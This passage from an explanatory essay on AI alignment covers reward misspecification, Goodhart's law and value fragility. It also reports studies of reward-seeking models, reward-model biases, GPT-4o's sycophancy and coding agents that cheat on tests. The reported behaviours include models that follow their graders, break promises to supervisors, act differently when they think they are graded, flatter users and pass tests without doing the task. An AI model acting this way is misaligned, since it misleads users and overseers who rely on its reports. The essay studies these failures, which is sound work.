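Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual response, choosing the simplest pair of planner and wants, can fail because some absurd pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be. One treats the person as perfectly rational and as wanting to do exactly what they did. Another gives the person no wants and a planner that produces their behaviour regardless. A third reverses the wants in the first pair and has the person always choose the worst option by their own standards. Each of these is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest possible explanation, however complicated the behaviour is. The sensible explanation, in which a person has ordinary wants and specific weaknesses, is likely to be longer because it also has to record which actions were mistakes.

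The message about User2's labels has the same structure. Describing her as wanting strawberries takes 141 extra bits to correct the 20 labels that are mistakes, while describing her as wanting whatever she presses the button for takes no corrections, because every label then counts as correct.

Adding raters helps only if their mistakes are independent. If three people each misjudge 2 per cent of the objects at random, a majority vote is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. But a plastic strawberry that fools one person will usually fool the other two, and on objects like that the vote is wrong about as often as a single rater.

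The theorem allows further assumptions about what counts as a mistake, for example that User2's opinion after cutting the object open overrides her opinion from across the room. Nobody would dispute this rule for strawberries. Such a rule is harder to find for values, where someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting judgements is the mistake. A guest may call a room comfortable in the evening and complain in the morning, and a patient may refuse treatment when frightened and ask for it when calm.

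### Do trained systems follow their graders?

Language models now learn from automated graders as well as from human ratings. The same reasoning applies, since the reward depends on the grader's verdict, whatever its designers meant it to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

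A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions when the grader and developers agree. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and similar documents that set the grader's preferences against the users'. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code, and users who preferred longer loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions. If it did so in 80 per cent of programs and the second copy in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

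Simpler experiments had failed, so the documents had to describe two parties in conflict. In one of them, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support European law, so it wrote comprehensions.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents described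 a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

Checks on models with known tendencies support the method. The researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and the measurement identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a model to cheat on tests. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in that model, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

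These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. They come mostly from coding tasks, and from versions of o3 that had not been through safety training, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in the models people use. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal. They also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. Most importantly for the argument about User2, they compared stages of a single run and did not vary how often the grader was wrong, so the growing gap might have little to do with grading mistakes.

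Two papers from late 2026 address how such a tendency could spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in a model's traits during reinforcement learning obey the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, this is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how strongly training favours each output, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to be favoured. A trait can therefore spread without being what the reward is for, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that score well. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues observed in language models.

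A small advantage in reward can add up under this equation. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers come from predicting the rater and always earn full reward, while the rest come from the intended rule and earn full reward 98 per cent of the time. If each round of training scales each strategy's share in proportion to its average reward, the rater-predicting share rises from 1 to 1.02 per cent in the first round and reaches half after about 230 rounds.

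*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose each successful use of a strategy doubles its odds. Over 20 rounds on one task, the odds double 20 times both for a habit that works only on that task and for a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, so neither gains on the other. If the 20 rounds cover 20 different tasks, the odds of each task-specific habit double only once, and the general strategy gains on each habit by a factor of more than 500,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a similar toy model, also finds that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

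This explains why training might favour general strategies over narrow habits, but "do what the developers intend" is also a general strategy. Varied training would favour it just as much if the graders rewarded it just as often. Whether a model will follow its graders or its developers depends on how common each strategy is at the start and how often the graders reward something the developers didn't want.

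We also could not tell from high scores which part of the grading process a model had come to pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take seriously several related motivations that also do well in training, and that these carry different risks. A model might also follow its grader only when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on many kinds of graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot as reliably as the ordinary version did until the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made a grader visible.

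## How much does it matter if the specification is slightly wrong?

Few specifications match their target exactly. If a thermostat reads half a degree high, the room ends up half a degree too cold and hardly anyone minds. Some writers on AI alignment think that if a powerful enough system pursued a goal about human values with an equally small error in it, people could lose almost everything they value.

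### The fragility of value

Fragility of value is the thesis that strongly optimising a goal that leaves out a small part of what people value can lose most of the value. Yudkowsky argued for it in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, using examples that each remove one thing from an otherwise complete set of human values. A machine that didn't share the human dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. One that placed no value on consciousness might fill the future with discoveries nobody is there to enjoy. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first. He thinks losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value.

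Yudkowsky accepted that some omissions would do less harm than others. But he suggested that if someone began randomly changing an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected that the examples all involve a person who writes down a list of values and forgets an item, which is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learns about faces from photographs also has an imperfect idea of them, but what it generates usually looks very much like a face. Grace expected a learned idea of human flourishing to be only slightly wrong too.

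Her comparison is good evidence that learned concepts don't fail the way lists do. However, an image generator produces faces like those in its training data, while a system that maximises a goal searches for whatever scores highest, which may resemble nothing in the data. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues produced images that were unrecognisable to people but that neural networks classified with high confidence.

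Grace also pointed out that the argument assumes a machine that takes over suddenly and keeps its goal forever. If people can keep correcting the machine, the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Corporations and political systems already pursue goals that differ somewhat from what most people value, and laws and social pressure partly restrain them.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different places under extreme optimisation. An earlier essay of his reconstructs the best formal argument he knows for it. A slightly wrong goal and the right one agree across the limited range of situations that people have seen, but a powerful search covers a far larger range, where the two may no longer be correlated. If so, the fact that a state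 is the best possible by the wrong goal gives no information about its true value, which should be about that of a random arrangement of matter, and so very low.

Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that a goal has to be exactly right, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also applies the argument to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but the classical utilitarian's ideal future is full of bliss and the negative utilitarian's is empty. If every small difference in values led to disaster, most people would be disastrous rulers by one another's standards. Carlsmith thinks many would do far better than that, which may suggest that value is less fragile than the argument implies.

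### A proxy that is almost perfect

The breakdown that Carlsmith describes is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose V is the true value of a state, Z is something irrelevant, and a system's goal is

score = 0.9V + 0.1Z.

In ordinary states, V and Z are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correlation between the score and the true value is 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.994. Within this range the error hardly matters, however thorough the search, because Z can add at most 0.1 to the score. Any state that scores 0.99 must therefore have a true value of at least 0.98.

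If the search then reaches a state where V is 0 and Z is 20, that state scores 2, twice as much as the best ordinary state, so the system chooses it even though it has no value. The correlation did not predict this because it was calculated only from ordinary states.

A more accurate goal would help. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the same state scores only 0.2, less than most ordinary states. But a worthless state would win again if the search could push Z above 100. Making the error ten times smaller protects against a search that can push Z ten times as high, but if Z has no limit, a powerful enough search could still find a worthless state that wins, however small the error.

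The example also depends on V having a lower maximum than Z. If the search could raise V to 20 as well, the best state would have both at 20 and the error would do no harm. The error causes a loss when V reaches its maximum before Z does, or when raising Z uses up something that V needs.

Random noise is a milder kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when a proxy is the true value plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

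Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise))

points of true value, where Var is the variance. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true value, each point of score is worth 0.8 points. The score exaggerates the result, but a higher score still means a better state on average. For true value to fall, something else has to go wrong, such as the search leaving the range where the proxy was accurate.

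### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain how true value can fall when everything people care about draws on the same limited resources. In their model, the world has several attributes, each with a minimum level. People always prefer more of each attribute, but increasing any of them uses more resources. A robot's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal until it can do no better.

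"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled. This holds even if nothing in the goal rewards lowering the omitted attributes. The Outcome Pump's user mentioned only his mother's distance from the building, so her life was an omitted attribute.

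Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Limits on users' attention and screen space mean that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the system's goal is revenue plus engagement. The starting numbers in this table are illustrative:

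| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises total value at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising but total value falls, ending below where it started.

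Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that the loss has no limit under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth shows why the second condition matters with a two-attribute example. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, with total value x + y and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If beauty can't go below 0, a robot that maximises only happiness reaches x = 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the robot gives up 10 units of beauty to gain 0.07 of happiness, reaching x = 4.32 and a total of about −5.7.

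Neth uses the example to criticise the theorem. With the minimum at 0, a world that starts with 2 units of each has a total of 4 and ends with 4.25, so the incomplete goal has improved it. The theorem also does not cover views on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, though incomplete goals can clearly do harm on those views too. Neth proposes a more modest condition, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A world that starts with 3 units of each meets this condition, and its total falls from 6 to 4.25.

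Leaving something out of the specification is sometimes harmless. In another of Neth's examples, x and y together can't exceed 5 and true value is x + 2y. Each unit of y takes the place of one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so a robot that ignores x and maximizes y also maximizes true value.

### Correcting the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The robot could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score would be a real gain. Or people could update its goal at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where the next unit of resources would add the most value. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two, so the owners were right to choose revenue and engagement.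 When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the owners should stop.

Updating the goal works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it gains something by doing so. A robot that might wreck well-being for almost no revenue is safe only if people switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their corrections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shapes of the value and resource functions.

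These results support Grace's view that the speed of correction matters, but they require a lot of the people making the corrections. Neth points out that people who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. He suggests the simpler rule of stopping when things start to get worse, which requires only that people know whether things are improving and that the system lets them switch it off.

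### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A goal can also go wrong by including something that people want only as a means. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends can be disastrous. In their example, an agent moves between three states. It usually waits a long time in the first, which has a reward of 0. It then passes through the second, which has a reward of −1, to reach the goal, which has a large reward, and then returns to the first state. The agent can also stay in the second state indefinitely.

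Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the second state 5 points because it leads towards the goal. Completing the cycle earns about 1.03 points per step, while staying in the second state earns 5. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any mistaken reward above about 1 point, a hundredth of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

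The example is sensitive to this error because the agent can't return to the rewarding state often and can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this example and leave a general version to future work, though they describe similar behaviour elsewhere. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on human comparisons climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung because its reward model gave points for being there.

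Ordinary reward learning can cause this confusion even when people make no mistakes. When people compare two short clips, they consider what is likely to happen next, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what the clips show. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the reward learned from unlimited data matches the future reward people expect from each state, apart from a constant, so more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error.

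### How much would a designer have to convey?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a safe goal would need, considering only goals that depend on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them. It calls an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between the outcomes two robots would produce. The first robot runs an untrained network and would probably fall over and do no harm. The second is superintelligent and has a randomly chosen goal, and it would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

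To stay above the threshold, the goal must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome and averaging over the environments it might face. D is a measure of how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing a random goal. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to identify enough safe ones to cover the alternatives.

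For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal would achieve about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is a lot to write by hand but less than the text used to train a large language model, although only part of that text is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the goal could need far more information, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

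The proof assumes that designers fix the goal in advance and that the agent knows its environment and maximises the goal perfectly. It also assumes that the value of an outcome is unrelated to whether the agent can attain it, and that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The last assumption rules out the generalisation that lets a network recognise new faces. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into kinds whose members all have the same value, and argue that a particular kind may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. This is doubtful for broad kinds. If the agent could nearly always leave things roughly as they are, and all such outcomes had the same value, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 4 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out a short specification, though it wouldn't prove that one is enough.

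The same paper includes a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, an agent can do better than nothing useful even if its goal contains very little information about what people want, as long as the designers limit how hard it pursues that goal.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Experiments with language models show the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure "true" quality cheaply. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices in 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

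As the proxy's score rose, the gold score rose too, then levelled off and fell. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The constants α and β describe how good the proxy is at first and how quickly it fails. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

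Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, failed more slowly. Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback should also help, but under Gao and colleagues' formula the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two gains as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining. Methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

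Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the measurement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It found that the highest achievable true quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it is proportional to that, 500 times as much data raises the peak by only about 40 per cent. The paper's theory also implies that designers can search harder as they collect more data, but that increasing n faster than roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons risks making the answers worse.

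In all these gold-model experiments, true quality is only another model's score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning problems with known answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test problems fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger test of 320 problems, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

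### Which goals tolerate an error?

An error in a goal's specification matters more if it changes which state scores highest than if it affects many cases. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond is wrong about neopentane but would still produce diamond, whereas a definition with the wrong number of bonds would produce graphite.

Errors in the weights of a goal can be much less serious than omissions. Suppose the recommendation system's goal includes all four attributes but gives well-being a weight of 0.8 when it should be 1. The system would choose about 5.2 for each of the other attributes and 4.2 for well-being. The total would be 19.9 instead of 20, a loss of less than half a per cent. If the goal left well-being out, the total would be 17.3 and well-being would be 0. The wrong weight does little harm because each extra unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last, which keeps the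 system from going to an extreme.

This partly reconciles Grace with Yudkowsky. A system that has learned from many examples may give every value roughly the right weight, and could then do nearly as well as one with the correct goal. But if its goal also rewards something irrelevant that can grow without limit, like Z, a strong enough search will give up everything else to get more of it. Tests on ordinary cases can't rule this out, because the error barely affects scores there.

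A small error in the specification does especially little harm when the goal is to keep a physical quantity at a fixed level. If a thermostat reads half a degree high, the room will be half a degree too cold, however powerful the heater is. A stronger search makes a difference only if it finds a way to change the reading without changing the room's temperature, such as putting a lamp under the sensor. Goals with no upper limit, such as making as much diamond as possible, are riskier because no amount is enough to end the search. Even so, a chemist can test the first few grams and find out if they are graphite instead.

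A goal about human values can go wrong in more ways, because it covers many things that compete for the same resources and nobody has a complete list of them. Early results may also mislead, because an incomplete goal often improves things at first, as it did for the recommendation system. Its owners could see revenue rising throughout, but they would have had to notice what was happening to well-being to know when to stop.

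## What do current systems learn from human ratings and from automatic checks?

Developers now train language models with two main signals, human ratings and automatic checks. They use human ratings, usually passed on through a reward model, to try to convey what people value. They use automatic checks to reward something a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches a known one. Flattery and tidy formatting can't change the result of such a check, just as they can't change the result of a chemist's test for diamond. Systems trained on checks therefore avoid the proxies that come from raters' tastes. But checks have gaps of their own, and a learner can pick up an irrelevant feature from either signal.

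### What do reward models respond to?

Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so a reward model that prefers them isn't necessarily biased towards length. To separate such effects, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites, and rewriting can change a text in other ways.

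The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For a question about exercise, the plain answer mentioned healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

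The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. For lists, they disagreed in 12.6 per cent of pairs, because people chose the lists about as often as the reward models did. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them on 40.6 per cent of those pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about half for people.

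The five features did not include confident tone, though jargon comes close because it can give a superficial impression of expertise. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a closer match, a sentence at the end of an answer that vouches for it. The researchers began with pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly. They added a line such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one, trying up to five combinations. In a separate test, they repeatedly replaced the words that most affected the scores with synonyms.

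On conversations about harmful subjects, the added sentences reversed between 27 and 76 per cent of the correct rankings, depending on the reward model, and the rewording reversed between 31 and 53 per cent. On factual questions, the added sentences reversed 99 per cent of the correct rankings for one reward model with safety training, the worst case. The researchers searched for changes that would reverse the rankings, so ordinary differences in wording would cause fewer reversals. However, reinforcement learning also searches for wording that scores well. The study assumes that people would have kept their original ranking, which is more plausible for a synonym than for a warning that an answer may be harmful.

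### Where do the biases come from?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train their reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time; the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

People preferred lists in the ratings and again in the controlled pairs. This preference is a proxy only if lists make answers look better organised without making them better, and more ratings of the same kind can't show whether this is the case.

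Jargon is a different case. It was more common in the preferred answers in the training data, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms. When answers differed in little else, people preferred less jargon, but the reward models still favoured more. This can happen even when every rating is right, as with the hotel guests' January ratings. Across all five features, the correlation between an answer having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

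Even a slight bias in a reward model can have a large effect on the language model trained against it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing lists 65.5 per cent of the time corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Choosing jargon 54.4 per cent of the time corresponds to about 0.18. If reinforcement learning finds the best compromise between the score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature, relative to an otherwise equal answer without it, by

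e^(b/β)

where b is the bonus and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the bonus for lists multiplies the odds by about 600 and the bonus for jargon by about 6. A model that used a list in one answer out of four would then use one almost every time, although the raters preferred lists only about two times out of three.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

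OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

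For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0 on the main signal and 2 on approval. If approval has 20 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. Raising that weight to 30 per cent narrows the lead to 0.7 to 0.6, and raising it to 40 per cent puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.8 to 0.6. A developer who tested either 10-point increase alone, starting from 20 per cent, would have seen the honest answer win.

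The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial measured user approval, as did the new reward, so it was badly suited to showing that approval had become a poor guide. The spare photographs in the tank story had the same weakness.

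Paid raters in the controlled pairs showed no strong liking for flattery, but they were reading flattery aimed at someone else. Users who press thumbs-up have just been flattered themselves, which may partly explain why their approval was a worse signal.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when a trial goes well. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models that summer, Anthropic's Claude models were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released after those tests, was substantially less sycophantic.

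### A reward for goblins

A reward can also favour something that nobody thought about. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the signal gave higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of datasets. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times as high as elsewhere.

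So far, the proxy was in the reward signal, and the model had learned what was rewarded. But mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality, where the reward never applied. OpenAI had also reused some of its models' answers as training examples, and many of these mentioned the creatures, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, so it had to add an instruction in its coding tool Codex telling the model not to mention goblins. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but sycophancy is harder to detect because no particular word marks it and a user may mistake it for good advice.

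### Correct answers and unnecessary searches

Checking only the final answer removes the rater's tastes from the training signal, but the model can still learn the wrong lesson. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where code helps. An agent earned 1 point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise.

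In each training run, the researchers attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. For example, they gave the factual questions a label that looked like an entry in a web index, then tested the agent on mathematics problems with and without the label.

On a set of school-level problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1 per cent of cases when the label was present and 0.9 per cent when it was absent. The label had little effect on an agent trained without any cue. The first agent's accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the label and 84.4 per cent without it, so a developer who looked only at final answers would have noticed almost nothing. Another cue, an instruction about how to mark the final answer, caused fewer needless searches on these problems but lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 per cent without the cue to 81.6 per cent with it.

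No training case had a wrong reward, so by that test the signal was not at fault. The label appeared only on factual questions, where searching was useful. The agent could therefore reach correct answers by following either rule, "search when the question needs a fact" or "search when the label is there", and it learned some of both.

Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems had little effect on how often agents ran Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues link this to how much the agents had learned, since accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent during training, while accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. In these experiments, an agent connected a cue with a tool only if it had learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, as needless searching rose by at most 3.5 percentage points when the researchers put the code-like cues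 on factual questions.

The dataset in this experiment was small and artificial, and the cue marked one kind of question perfectly. Larger datasets would usually contain exceptions that help a system distinguish the cue from the kind of question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a correct check doesn't prevent this kind of mistake than of how often the mistake happens.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 points for each one that wasn't. A correct answer with two needless searches then scored no more than a wrong answer with none. Needless searches on the mathematics problems almost disappeared, and accuracy didn't fall. The fix added a rating to an automatic check, because whether a search is necessary is a matter of judgement.

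### Passing a check without doing the task

Sometimes the check itself rewards the wrong thing. Tests on a program try a limited number of cases, so a program can pass them all without doing what it was meant to do. When this happens in training, the model gets full reward for work it hasn't done. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* points out that weak tests also accept honest attempts with mistakes in them.

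*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. Cheating is hard to measure because a model that passes a test may have done so honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this uncertainty by changing the tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Every honest solution fails, so any pass shows that the model ignored the written task.

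The researchers told the models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. When they changed a single expected result in each task, OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from large software projects, though on only 2.9 per cent of short programming problems. They also tried several ways to reduce cheating on tasks whose tests contradicted one another:

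| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
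| A way to stop and ask for human help | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Letting models report that a task was impossible reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, but the large drops in other models suggest that much of the cheating happened because they had no accepted alternative. Ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution, so these percentages don't measure how often models cheat in normal work. Rogero cites two measurements that come closer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard coding benchmark, and judged that in 63 per cent of them Claude had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight, and judged that nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained severe cases.

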